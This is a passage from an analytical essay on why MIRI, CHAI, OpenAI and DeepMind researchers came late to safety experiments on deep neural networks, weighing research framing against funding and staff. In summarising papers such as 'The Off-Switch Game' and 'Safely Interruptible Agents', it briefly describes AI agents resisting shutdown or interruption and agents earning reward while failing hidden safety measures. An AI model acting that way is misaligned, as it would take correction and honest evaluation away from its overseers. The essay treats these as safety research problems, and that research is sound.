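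One of the agenda's eight problems shows how theoretical the agenda was. If a classifier has learned to recognise cats from pictures of house cats and dogs, those pictures don't settle whether a tiger counts as a cat. A safe system would notice the ambiguity and ask a person. In the talk published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor began with an existing method called "knows what it knows" learning. The learner has a set of candidate rules, one of which is true. For each new picture, it can either give a probability that the picture shows a cat or ask for the label. It loses if a probability it gives is off by more than a fixed margin, so a sensible learner asks for the label unless the rules that have done well so far nearly agree.

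Such a learner can very probably avoid losing without asking too often, but only if the set of rules is small or the rules are simple linear ones. The true rule also has to be in the set, which is unrealistic, because the world is more complicated than any hypothesis a computer can store. Taylor tried to relax this. Let Q(f) be the probability that the system initially gives to a rule f, and P(f) the probability that it ideally should give. Taylor assumed that, for some number k and every rule f,

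Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k.

If k is 10, the system may underrate the right rule by a factor of ten but cannot rule it out. Early results suggested that such a system could, at least in some cases, perform fairly well while avoiding catastrophic mistakes. By mid-2017 Taylor thought this line of work was probably a dead end.

This work was mathematics about learning systems, and Taylor contrasted it with *Concrete Problems*, which had a more empirical focus. It didn't require a graphics card, and MIRI could have afforded it in 2014, so a shortage of computing can't explain why it stalled.

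### Why the agenda stalled

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives Nate Soares's scores for each area of research, from 1 for limited progress to 5 for sizable progress. Most work on the machine-learning agenda came under "error tolerance" and "value specification", which scored 1 and 2 for 2016. Soares expected both to score 1 in 2017. Logical uncertainty, the part of agent foundations that had produced logical induction, scored 5 for 2016.

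Taylor thought the main reason was that the problems were very hard. The group had chosen them because they seemed important and might be solvable, whereas researchers in agent foundations usually began with a strong intuition that a solution existed. Taylor also strongly preferred theory, and these problems did not suit a purely theoretical approach. For some, it was unclear how to state the problem mathematically, let alone what would count as a solution.

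Taylor was officially in charge of the agenda but "mostly did other things", including work on logical induction and on why Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed. Taylor admitted that this made the official story somewhat misleading. An announcement that half a team has started on an agenda is therefore weak evidence of how its members spent their time.

This account favours the framing explanation, at least if framing includes taste in methods. Taylor had a mandate to work on machine learning and did not blame a lack of money, staff or hardware. But someone who enjoyed experiments might have made more progress on the same problems. With one or two such people, MIRI might have kept the agenda going when its leader lost interest.

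Instead, most of the people behind it left. By March 2017 Critch had begun a two-year stint at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, as the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI March 2017 Newsletter* (2017) records. Taylor's explanation was public by June, when Bensinger's *June 2017 Newsletter* (2017) linked to it. MIRI reported in its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that Taylor and LaVictoire had left, that four full-time researchers had joined, and that its research priorities had "shifted somewhat" as a result. At least three of the four, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, later produced work in agent foundations. The same newsletter announced a $1.01 million gift from an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, the largest MIRI had ever received. Of the four people who had written the machine-learning agenda, only Yudkowsky was still working full time at MIRI when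 it received the gift.

### New directions, announced before the large gifts

MIRI decided to change its research direction before it received the million-dollar gift and Open Philanthropy's larger grant, though its income had already grown in 2016. At the end of April 2017, it announced that it would spend the year on new, exploratory research and keep that work private. It was also hiring software engineers to build and test safety ideas "related to machine learning".

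MIRI gave a change in its forecasts as the reason. AlphaGo had shown that existing methods met surprisingly few obstacles when scaled up to a game as hard as Go, and more money and talent were flowing into AI. MIRI's researchers still saw a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built human-level AI by 2035, but on average they thought earlier dates moderately more likely than before. They also thought human-level AI would probably have more in common with the machine learning of the day if it came early.

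The gifts did not cause this decision, although comparing 2016 with 2018 would suggest that they did. Benya Fallenstein had begun the predecessor of one strand of the new work even earlier, in about 2015. The money determined how many people MIRI could hire to pursue ideas it already had.

*2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018) described those ideas. MIRI was looking for new foundations for optimisation as an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network. The new methods were meant to be as widely applicable as gradient descent but easier to understand and to direct at a chosen goal. They did not have to be as fast, and Soares did not expect them to classify pictures of cats any time soon. MIRI was also looking for parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and experimenting on alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had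 yet put into a computer simulation.

The new work involved building software, unlike most of MIRI's earlier research. MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language popular with people who like formal logic. Its researchers often thought about the code in terms of type theory, a branch of logic that classifies expressions by what kind of thing they stand for. Soares called the work "quite contiguous" with agent foundations and warned that people who were not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by this either. The researchers were "not particularly focused on deep neural networks", though Soares thought that contact with such a lively field might give them ideas. MIRI was not drawn to making current systems more robust, because it believed that an advanced AI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align.

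MIRI's new engineers could therefore write code every day without moving the group closer to deep learning. Someone who counted engineers, or measured the share of the budget spent on programming, would have seen a turn to experimental work in 2018 and mistaken it for the one at OpenAI and DeepMind.

### What the money paid for

In its review of 2018, MIRI itemised the extra spending. Nine research interns, who stayed for an average of two and a half months, added about $170,000. Securing and renovating a new office cost about $300,000 more than planned. Most of the other extra recruitment spending went towards eight workshops that year on AI risk for computer scientists. MIRI also raised the salaries of some staff whose pay was well below market rates. Computing was not among the main increases it listed.

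MIRI's most expensive recruit was Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer who joined in 2018 and wanted to make programming languages both efficient and highly reliable. According to ProPublica, he earned $428,513 in 2019, almost three times as much as Yudkowsky and more than the $300,000 that AI Impacts roughly estimated as the full yearly cost of a safety researcher at a technology company. By 2019 MIRI could evidently match a company salary for someone it badly wanted, and it used the money to hire a Haskell expert.

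Some of the new staff did know deep learning. Jeremy Schlatter, who joined in 2019, had contributed to OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2. Evan Hubinger had interned at MIRI in 2018 and helped write "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems", which considers how training might produce a system that pursues goals of its own. Hubinger then joined the staff and worked on prosaic alignment, Christiano's name for aligning AI built by scaling up known machine-learning methods. In 2020 Hubinger published a comparison of 11 proposals for doing this. MIRI employed people who took deep learning seriously and let them publish, but their work was mainly theoretical and was not the main use of the new money.

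### Failure in 2020 and a second windfall

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports Soares's view that the private project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". Soares described it as an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that could be aligned without relying on machine learning in the style of gradient descent. Soares listed mistakes in carrying out the project, the difficulty of the subject and flaws in the underlying theory as possible reasons, but did not mention a shortage of money. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year.

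This failure is more informative than the rise in income. In 2017 MIRI already had promising plans, so it is not surprising that it spent the new money on them. At the end of 2020 its leaders had lost faith in those plans and were looking for others, and MIRI had net assets of $9.6 million. They could have tried large experiments on neural networks, as several other groups were doing, but they remained pessimistic about most existing alignment proposals and wrote that their next directions were unlikely to resemble those popular elsewhere. This may partly have been a considered judgement about several years of other people's research rather than loyalty to an old picture of AI, but in either case the reason was not a lack of money.

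MIRI received even more the following year, when an anonymous investor gave it cryptocurrency that it sold for $15.6 million and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million, according to *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). MIRI could use only $2.5 million of the larger gift in each of the next four years, but it didn't need more because its spending fell to $6.8 million in 2021 and $5.3 million in 2022. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) reports that MIRI scaled back its ambitions for alignment research in those years while it reconsidered its strategy.

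MIRI then moved away from technical research. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) gives policy and communications a higher priority, and Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had closed its agent foundations team. New donations have not reversed this so far. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists $3.4 million from the fundraiser, $10 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which together roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

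### Was the shortage one of people?

Those who favour the resource explanation can reply that MIRI was short of people, and that it could not quickly fix this with money. It hired only three researchers in 2018, though it had millions in the bank. The researchers most interested in machine learning had left, and candidates with similar skills could work at OpenAI or DeepMind with colleagues who shared their interests. In December 2017 MIRI especially wanted engineers with machine-learning experience. A year later Soares wrote that applicants did not need a background in machine learning. If few suitable people had applied in the meantime, MIRI may have adjusted its requirements, and perhaps its research, to suit the people it could hire. It has not published how many offers such candidates turned down, which would help to test this.

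Soares also wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by adding "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". This supports the view that skilled people were scarce, but MIRI needed such unusual mathematicians because of the problems it had chosen. A group that wanted to run experiments on neural networks in 2015 would have needed competent programmers with some knowledge of machine learning, who were expensive but far more numerous. This shortage is therefore a mediator. The framing led MIRI to agent foundations, which required rare people, and their rarity limited how fast MIRI could grow. The shortage does not explain why MIRI chose agent foundations over neural networks.

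The new directions come close to testing this, because they removed the need for rare mathematicians. Soares believed good engineers from many backgrounds could now contribute, and by the end of 2019 MIRI had added eight research staff. The shortage had eased considerably, but MIRI's main project was still an alternative to deep learning.

The best evidence for the resources explanation comes from 2015 and 2016. A modest increase in income paid for four researchers, three of them wrote an agenda on machine learning, and half the team took it up. But if resources alone explained the turn, MIRI should have done more of this work once it could afford more people. The agenda had stalled before the large gifts arrived, and MIRI did not revive it afterwards.

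MIRI's record seems perhaps four times as likely if framing alone kept it from deep learning as if a lack of resources alone did. This is stronger evidence than the result of the 2015 competition, because MIRI had enough money to hire engineers, several years to do so, and a free choice of subject. It does little to separate "framing alone" from "either enough", because MIRI never adopted the outlook of the machine-learning laboratories while it was poor, so nobody knows whether a lack of money would have stopped it then.

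### Weak points in the comparison

Cryptocurrency made up 42% of MIRI's contributions in 2017, and many of these gifts came during a market peak that December. The rise in income was close to random in one respect, since the price of Ethereum had nothing to do with whether MIRI was ready to study neural networks. But the price only affected how much the donors could give and when. They chose MIRI because they liked its work, and a group with other views would have attracted other donors. The comparison therefore shows what happened when supporters of a research programme gave it more money, but not what MIRI would have done with a grant restricted to experiments on deep networks.

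Secrecy is a bigger problem, because the rise in income that might have changed MIRI's research also helped make that research harder to observe. Soares listed several drawbacks of the 2018 policy of keeping most research private, including the difficulty of attracting donors who could not see the work, and said these were why MIRI had not adopted it years earlier. The policy had become workable partly because funding was less of a bottleneck.

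MIRI warned in 2020 that its public papers did not represent its research as a whole, so they are a poor guide to it. Soares's general descriptions are more useful. They give no results, but they rule out deep learning as the basis of the main project. Smaller projects, such as the private experiments on alignment problems, could still have used neural networks without outsiders knowing.

Other things changed at about the same time as MIRI's income. Deep learning kept succeeding, and MIRI's researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner and to think it more likely to resemble existing systems. Both changes should have made neural networks more attractive, which makes it more surprising that MIRI's main project avoided them. The departures of Taylor and LaVictoire, however, made work on neural networks less likely. If they had stayed until the money arrived, they could have hired people to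 continue the machine-learning agenda, although Taylor had already lost confidence in it.

MIRI is also only one organisation. Its spending was more than half of AI Impacts' estimate for the field in 2014, but only about a quarter by 2016. A study of MIRI alone misses how its spending affected other organisations. Several people who attended its 2018 workshops later joined other safety organisations, so MIRI may have helped to staff groups that worked on neural networks.

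The growth of those groups makes it harder to apply the result to the original delay. In 2018 Soares recommended the safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI as good places to work. MIRI could leave deep learning to them and concentrate on what they neglected. In 2013 no such teams existed, and a rich MIRI might have had more reason to do some of that work itself. But Yudkowsky said that year that neural networks had "lost", which suggests the work would not have been a high priority.

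## Comparing groups and following researchers who moved

MIRI kept much the same framing while its income rose, so we can't tell from its record what a group with a different framing would have done on a small budget. To find out, we need to look at other groups and at researchers who moved between them.

### What a comparison needs

John Stuart Mill set out the logic of such comparisons in *A System of Logic* (1843). In his method of difference, we compare two cases that are alike in every relevant way except one. If the outcome occurs in only one case, the difference is its cause or part of its cause. To test resources this way, we need groups with the same framing but different resources, and to test framing, we need the reverse. In his method of agreement, we compare cases that share an outcome and only one possible cause. If a well-equipped university centre and a poor non-profit both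 turned to deep learning late, and had nothing in common but their framing of AI, that would be evidence for the framing explanation.

Real groups differ in many ways. Azoulay and colleagues reduced this problem in their study of scientists' deaths by comparing changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, such as a stronger taste for theory in one of them.

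This method requires a record from before the change. CHAI at Berkeley and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind had most of their advantages from the start, so they have no earlier period to compare. For these groups we have to rely on Mill's cruder method.

### Four combinations of framing and resources

| | Few resources | Better resources |
|---|---|---|
| **Utility framing** | MIRI | CHAI |
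| **Machine-learning framing** | Paul Christiano before OpenAI | Safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind |

The next table gives the dates and funding.

| Group | Began | Money | First safety paper on deep networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000, with mathematical research from 2013 | Income of $2.4 million in 2016 | Theory only, June 2019 |
| CHAI | August 2016 | $5.6 million over five years, plus smaller grants | April 2017 or May 2019, depending on what counts |
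| Christiano alone | By 2013 | A student's funding, then a 2015 grant | None before mid-2016 |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | $1 billion pledged, far less received | June 2017 |
| DeepMind | Company 2010, safety group by 2016 | Google's backing from 2014 | June 2017 |

The last two rows share the human-preferences paper, which OpenAI and DeepMind wrote together, so the two rows count as one piece of evidence about timing.

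### CHAI as the main test

CHAI had a framing close to MIRI's and much better access to people who understood deep learning, so it should help separate the two explanations. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) dates CHAI's launch grant to 29 August 2016. Open Philanthropy gave it $5,555,550 over five years, and Stuart Russell had about $2.1 million from other sources, most of it spread over ten years. Russell thought the centre could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year.

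CHAI's advantage over MIRI was expertise, not money. Its launch grant came to about $1.1 million a year, less than half of MIRI's income in 2016. But one of its founding investigators, Pieter Abbeel, was a leading specialist in deep reinforcement learning. In March 2016, before CHAI opened, Abbeel, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine published a method for training a deep network to infer a robot's goal from human demonstrations. CHAI therefore started with the skills to study how neural networks learn human goals.

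CHAI's framing is harder to classify. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) rejects what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed, known objective. In CHAI's model, the machine tries to satisfy human preferences but is uncertain what they are, and learns about them from human behaviour. As in the older picture, it still chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, although the utility is now a person's.

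"The Off-Switch Game", one of CHAI's first papers, shows what this work was like. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates its first version to 24 November 2016. A robot can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Let u be the action's value to the person, with zero for switching off. The robot does not know u, but the person does and will allow the action only if u is positive. On average, the robot's three options are worth

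acting: E[u]; switching off: 0; waiting: E[max(u, 0)],

where E means the average over what the robot thinks u might be. Waiting is never worth less than either alternative. If the robot gives a 60% chance to u = 10 and a 40% chance to u = −10, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6. If it is sure that u is positive, it gains nothing by waiting. As Russell acknowledges, a robot that wrongly believes it already knows what people want can still resist being switched off.

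This argument requires no neural network or computer. Most of CHAI's best-known early papers made similar arguments or tested the ideas in small simulations and on robots.

CHAI's list of publications includes one early paper on deep networks, "Translating Neuralese" (April 2017), by Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein. They studied networks that had learned to cooperate by sending each other strings of numbers, and translated the messages into English by finding phrases that would lead a listener to similar beliefs. Making networks easier to interpret is now a large part of safety research, but Andreas and Klein specialised in language processing and would probably have written the paper without any concern about advanced AI. It therefore does not count under Riedel and Deibel's rule about motives.

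The clearest case is "Adversarial Policies", a May 2019 paper by Adam Gleave and others. They trained an attacking network to play simulated contact games against a network that was already good at them. The attacker often won by falling over in a way that confused its opponent, rather than by playing well. Russell describes this paper under "other research outputs", separately from the work on CHAI's new model.

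CHAI thus took either 8 or 33 months to publish a safety paper on deep networks, compared with 18 months for OpenAI. If the longer figure is right, a lack of skill does not explain the wait. Russell wanted to rebuild AI on new foundations and hoped to show that the resulting machines would be provably beneficial. The record therefore favours framing, but only slightly, because a university centre has less control over its members than a company does. Abbeel, for example, could study deep networks elsewhere and leave the theory of human preferences to CHAI.

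### Christiano before and after joining OpenAI

Christiano is the only entry in the table with a machine-learning framing and few resources. He trained in the theory group of Berkeley's computer science department. *What just happened?* reports that he was doing significant alignment research by 2013 and wrote several papers on agent foundations.

Christiano's views had changed by early 2016. The index to *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, last updated on 2 February that year, lists about 40 posts. In *Research directions in AI control*, a post on the website Arbital, he wanted to work with existing AI techniques and speculate as little as possible about future ones. He preferred "act-based" systems, which do what a person would do or approve of, to "goal-directed" systems, which pursue an outcome. Goal-directed systems seemed to depend on advances nobody had made, whereas researchers could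 start on act-based ones immediately. In another post, *Scalable AI control*, he argued that keeping control of systems as they improved in foreseeable ways was already hard enough.

Christiano had therefore given up much of the older framing before joining a laboratory. *Research directions* also lists two topics close to the later human-preferences paper: using scarce human feedback efficiently, and designing feedback for reinforcement learning. A 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute supported this work, but he seems to have run no safety experiments on deep networks at the time.

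In June 2016, MIRI (2016) reported that Christiano had joined OpenAI as an intern. By October he was first author of *Transfer from Simulation to Real World through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model* (Christiano, Shah and colleagues, 2016), a paper on using deep networks to transfer behaviour learned in a simulator to a real robot. At each step the simulator predicted where the robot should end up, and a network chose the action most likely to get it there. The paper was about robotics rather than safety, but it shows how quickly someone trained in theory could start working with neural networks in the right surroundings.

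Christiano made the best-known case for prosaic alignment in an essay of 19 November 2016. He saw a more than 10% chance that people would build human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. They would probably train it by reinforcement learning, and nobody knew how to make such a system pursue human wishes instead of an easily measured reward. He argued that building the system would not by itself reveal a solution, so researchers had little reason to wait before working on the problem. Some MIRI researchers thought the problem was probably impossible to solve. Christiano replied that impossibility is hard to establish, but that strong evidence of it would be valuable because it might persuade developers to change course.

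The essay appeared about five months after he joined OpenAI, so it doesn't show that he changed his mind before he had a laboratory. The earlier blog posts are better evidence of that. The essay also weakens the claim that he lacked only equipment, because it says researchers needed new ideas for the main alignment proposals before they would know which experiments to run.

OpenAI later hired Christiano full time. Its *Team update*, written when the company had 45 people, lists him among several former interns who had stayed. It also announces the arrival of Tom Brown, previously the chief technology officer of a start-up, who went on to co-author the human-preferences paper. Christiano led the research for that paper, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*.

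In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used a simple formula to link people's choices between video clips to rewards. If the predicted rewards add up to R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other, the method takes the probability that a person prefers the first clip to be

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

An option whose predicted reward is one point higher than the other's has a probability of about 73% of being chosen. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until the choices people made have a high probability. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, although nobody knew how to write a reward function for one.

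Paid contractors spent between half an hour and five hours comparing clips for each task. Their labor was cheap, but an agent needed thousands of hours of simulated play to master an Atari game. Other researchers had trained agents from human comparisons since about 2011, but in much simpler settings and with hand-designed features. Christiano and colleagues saw their main contribution as scaling the method up to deep networks, which a student working alone would have struggled to do.

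Christiano's record therefore somewhat supports the resource explanation. He changed his framing while he had few resources and published a safety experiment on deep networks within about a year of joining a laboratory. But he had held the new views for perhaps a year before that, which is a short time for a theorist to learn to run experiments.

### Where the DeepMind team belongs

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million, according to Business Insider. In an earlier version of the story, Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega for its safety group, and that it was unclear when the group had formed. The table therefore gives only the latest date by which the group could have formed.

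DeepMind's best-known safety paper of 2016 was theoretical. In "Safely Interruptible Agents", Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI asked how to keep an agent from learning to avoid interruptions that reduce its reward. They proved that one common learning method already prevents this and that others can be modified to do the same.

Many of the people involved came from the same theoretical tradition. Shane Legg, the co-founder who supported safety work, had been a doctoral student of Marcus Hutter, who is best known for AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Leike was also Hutter's student, and Orseau had worked with both of them. AIXI is very close to the picture of AI as a utility maximiser,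 so there is a good case for moving DeepMind's team into the same cell as CHAI.

DeepMind had many deep learning engineers, but its safety team could not necessarily hire the ones it wanted. *What just happened?*, whose writer joined DeepMind in 2018, reports that the team had trouble recruiting and mainly hired people without traditional machine learning backgrounds.

### How the placings decide the verdict

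MIRI faced both obstacles, the utility framing and a shortage of resources, and turned late. OpenAI faced neither and turned fairly early. All four hypotheses about the delay allow for that, but they disagree about whether one obstacle could delay a group by itself. The verdict therefore depends on the other two cells, where a group faced only one:

| | Machine-learning framing, few resources: late | Machine-learning framing, few resources: early |
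|---|---|---|
| **Utility framing, better resources: late** | Either obstacle is enough to delay a group | Only the framing delays a group |
| **Utility framing, better resources: early** | Only the shortage of resources delays a group | The two obstacles delay a group only when both are present |

One disputed paper or one change of label can reverse the result. If CHAI turned to deep learning in 2019 and Christiano did so only at OpenAI, then each faced only one obstacle, and either obstacle was enough to cause a delay. If "Translating Neuralese" counts, or if DeepMind belongs in the same cell as CHAI, the groups fit "resources alone". If Christiano's blog posts count as work on neural networks, the result moves to the right-hand column.

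The cell for a machine-learning framing and few resources contains only one student, for perhaps a year. Two other students might belong there, but their cases support different explanations. Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford had criticised MIRI's framing by 2013 and knew machine learning well, but his first clear safety experiment on a neural network seems to date from January 2018, when he, Aditi Raghunathan and Percy Liang published a way to guarantee that a small network would resist adversarial examples. Dan Hendrycks was an undergraduate in October 2016, when he and Kevin Gimpel published a simple test for whether a network is likely to be wrong, based on the probability it assigns to its top answer. They cited *Concrete Problems* as a reason to work on detecting such errors, and they published eight months before OpenAI and DeepMind did.

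Hendrycks had little money, but he had the relevant skills and a supervisor who worked with neural networks. His case suggests that, by 2016, people with the right outlook and training could do useful safety experiments cheaply. Steinhardt's case suggests that outlook and training were not enough in 2013, though he may simply have preferred other problems.

Even a clear pattern among four groups would be weak evidence. If two of the four had turned early, they would be the two with better resources one time in six by chance, because four groups form six possible pairs. The groups are not independent either. Abbeel was a founding investigator at CHAI and a co-author of Christiano's OpenAI robotics paper. Christiano and colleagues also described the human-preferences method as a possible instance of CHAI's framework. In MIRI's machine-learning agenda, Taylor (2016) drew on Christiano's writing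 from the year before.

### The movers method

Researchers who changed employers provide the earlier record that the new groups lack. Labour economists use such people to find out whether some firms pay more because they are generous or because they hire better workers. John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis introduced the approach in 1999 with data on French workers. In simplified form, they assumed that

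wage = worker's effect + firm's effect + year's effect + chance.

The worker's effect includes lasting qualities such as ability and education. It is the same before and after a move, so it drops out when we subtract one wage from the other:

change in wage = (new firm − old firm) + change between years + change in chance.

If someone moves from firm A to firm B and their pay rises by $15,000, while people who stayed at A gained $5,000 over the same period, the move accounts for $10,000. The same reasoning applies to research if we replace pay with the share of a person's safety papers that use deep networks.

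The method works only if people don't move for reasons connected to the outcome. A worker whose pay was already rising quickly might be more likely both to move and to earn more afterwards. Economists check for this by looking at wages in the years before a move and by comparing moves in opposite directions. If firm B really pays $10,000 more than firm A, people who move from B to A should lose about that much. If people mostly move to jobs that suit them unusually well, those moving in either direction should gain. David Card, Jörg Heining and Patrick Kline found gains and losses of similar size in West German data in 2013, which supports the method for wages. Nobody has enough data to run the same test on AI safety researchers.

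### Three researchers from one theoretical group

Jan Leike, Daniel Filan and Tom Everitt all worked with Hutter in Australia on the theory of idealised agents, so comparing them controls for some differences in training.

In 2015 Leike and Hutter published "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality", which shows how badly AIXI can go wrong if it starts with unfortunate beliefs. For example, AIXI may start out almost certain that any departure from a fixed routine will end all future reward. As long as the routine earns some reward, AIXI never departs from it, so it never discovers its mistake. In 2016 Leike wrote a paper with MIRI's Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein on how idealised agents can predict one another. He also gave a talk on "General Reinforcement Learning" at an event series run by MIRI and FHI. The recording was online by September (MIRI, 2016).

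Leike then joined DeepMind, and by June 2017 he was second author of the human-preferences paper. That November he and his colleagues published "AI Safety Gridworlds", a set of small puzzles with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Deep reinforcement learning agents often earned the reward but did badly on the hidden measure. In 2018 he was first author of "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling", which proposed using AI systems trained on human feedback to help people judge the next, more capable systems.

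Leike's methods changed far more than his picture of AI did. The 2018 agenda still describes an agent that maximises reward, and its references include formal work by Everitt and Hutter. Before joining DeepMind, he published nothing to suggest he was already moving towards experiments on deep networks. His case suggests that colleagues, engineers and hardware can change a researcher's work without first changing the framing. That counts against the two hypotheses under which the older framing alone was enough to cause the delay. If either were right, the framing should have kept Leike away from deep networks whatever resources he had.

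Filan went to CHAI. In 2016 he, Everitt and two others had published a paper on when a rational agent would choose to change its own goals. They concluded that the ability to change goals is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of the change and judges them by its current goals. In June 2018 CHAI announced his post on making the inner workings of machine-learning systems understandable. His first paper on the subject, written with Andrew Critch, Russell and others, came out in 2020. They reported that neural networks fall into surprisingly separate clusters of connections.

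Filan took almost four years to go from a theoretical paper to one on neural networks, whereas Leike took about a year. This fits the idea that CHAI's framing or its thinner engineering support slowed people down. But Leike arrived at DeepMind with a doctorate and joined a project Christiano was leading, while Filan was a student who had to find a topic.

Everitt helped with the gridworld experiments and later joined DeepMind, but remained mainly a theorist. In 2019 he and three colleagues published a method that uses causal diagrams to work out what an agent has an incentive to observe or influence. DeepMind could have given him the opportunity to train large networks, so he probably stayed with theory because he preferred it.

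Critch also stayed with theory after moving. He left MIRI for CHAI with a proof about programs that read each other's code and cooperate, based on a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited computing power. According to Russell, he developed it at MIRI and took it through peer review at CHAI. It appeared in 2019, a year before Filan's paper on neural networks. Better surroundings didn't quickly change what Critch worked on, though finishing an existing project is only weak evidence of what he would have started.

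### Why people moved

Laboratories choose researchers who suit them, and researchers choose laboratories where they can do the work they want. This selection affects Christiano's case the most. He had argued for studying existing AI techniques before he moved to OpenAI, and Brockman's *Team update* introduced him as a student who had written extensively about AI safety. His change of framing may have caused both the move and the experiments that followed. If so, OpenAI's resources were a mediator between his framing and the experiments, and someone with the older framing might not have wanted the job.

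Selection is less obvious in Leike's case, because his publications show no such change before the move. He may still have chosen DeepMind because he already wanted to run experiments. The move also gave him engineers, hardware, new colleagues and new expectations at once, so the movers method can at best measure their combined effect.

Moves in the opposite direction would help, but there are very few. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit. His best-known work there was again theoretical, starting with a December 2021 report on how to elicit a trained network's knowledge, but he kept working on the kind of AI that had interested him since 2015. On its face, this suggests that resources influenced his methods and framing influenced his choice of problem. However,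 he left a well-equipped laboratory voluntarily, perhaps to return to theory.

Jeremy Schlatter also left OpenAI, where he had built tools for recording people's demonstrations of tasks, and joined MIRI in 2019. If he stopped working on deep networks at MIRI, that would suggest that the setting strongly affected his work. But MIRI was keeping most of its research private by then, so its publications may not show whether he stopped.

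## What participants said then and what they say now

The two explanations of the late turn differ on what researchers wanted to do and what stopped them, while papers record what researchers did. Often only the people involved know whether they thought of an experiment and dropped it. Jeremy Schlatter, for example, could tell an interviewer whether he gave up deep networks at MIRI.

Likelihood ratios apply to people's statements too. Suppose a researcher blames a lack of experiments on a shortage of engineers. If that explanation is convenient, researchers might give it 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. They would be less willing to admit that they had turned good engineers away. They might say so 30% of the time if they had and 5% of the time if they hadn't, a ratio of six. These numbers are invented to illustrate why one embarrassing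 admission can outweigh several convenient explanations.

### How recollections go wrong

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%. Those who had learned that the British won put it at about 57%, although they were supposed to judge from the same account. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to Peking and Moscow. When the students later tried to remember their predictions, most recalled giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened.

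Everyone who now writes about the late turn knows that deep learning succeeded. Former sceptics may remember having had fewer doubts, and critics may think AlexNet made that success easier to predict than it did. This hindsight bias favours the framing explanation, because it makes researchers seem to have stubbornly ignored an obvious winner rather than one of several uncertain methods, which would hardly need explaining.

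People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice with a plausible theory of why anyone would make it.

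Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that this claim was too sweeping. In many of the experiments behind it, each participant saw only one condition and could not have known what would have happened in the other. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are thinking during a task or just after it, but are less reliable when asked later to explain what they did. MIRI's researchers similarly lived through only one history. They can say whether an engineer turned down a job, but are not much better placed than outsiders to judge what would have changed if the engineer had accepted.

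The sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay found another problem when they interviewed 34 biochemists about a long dispute over how cells store energy. *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984) reports that scientists usually presented their own views as following from the experimental evidence, but attributed views they thought mistaken to their colleagues' stubbornness, rivalry, strong personalities or failure to understand the theory. People on opposite sides explained each other's views this way, so the pattern does not show who was right.

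The same habit would distort accounts of the turn. MIRI's critics will tend to say it was attached to an old picture of AI, and its staff will tend to say they followed the arguments. So how often an interviewer hears the framing explanation will depend partly on how many critics agree to talk.

### Rules for weighing a statement

A statement from the time usually deserves more weight than a later one, because the speaker did not yet know how things would turn out. So does a statement that goes against the speaker's interests. An account given to colleagues who know the work deserves more weight than one given to donors, who usually can't tell if it is false. Readers can check a claim that contains a date, a name or a sum of money, but not a claim about what the mood was.

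| Statement | When | Whose interest it served | Audience | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: neural networks had "lost" | 2013, at the time | Nobody's in particular | Critics and a possible donor | Published transcript |
| Soares: MIRI's work could "scale up dramatically" | 2015, at the time | The speaker's | Donors | Later hiring and spending |
| Taylor: "mostly did other things" | 2017, within about a year | Went against the speaker's | Colleagues | Publications, in part |
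| Soares: the main project had "largely failed" | 2020, at the time | Went against the speaker's | Donors and the public | None, since the research is private |

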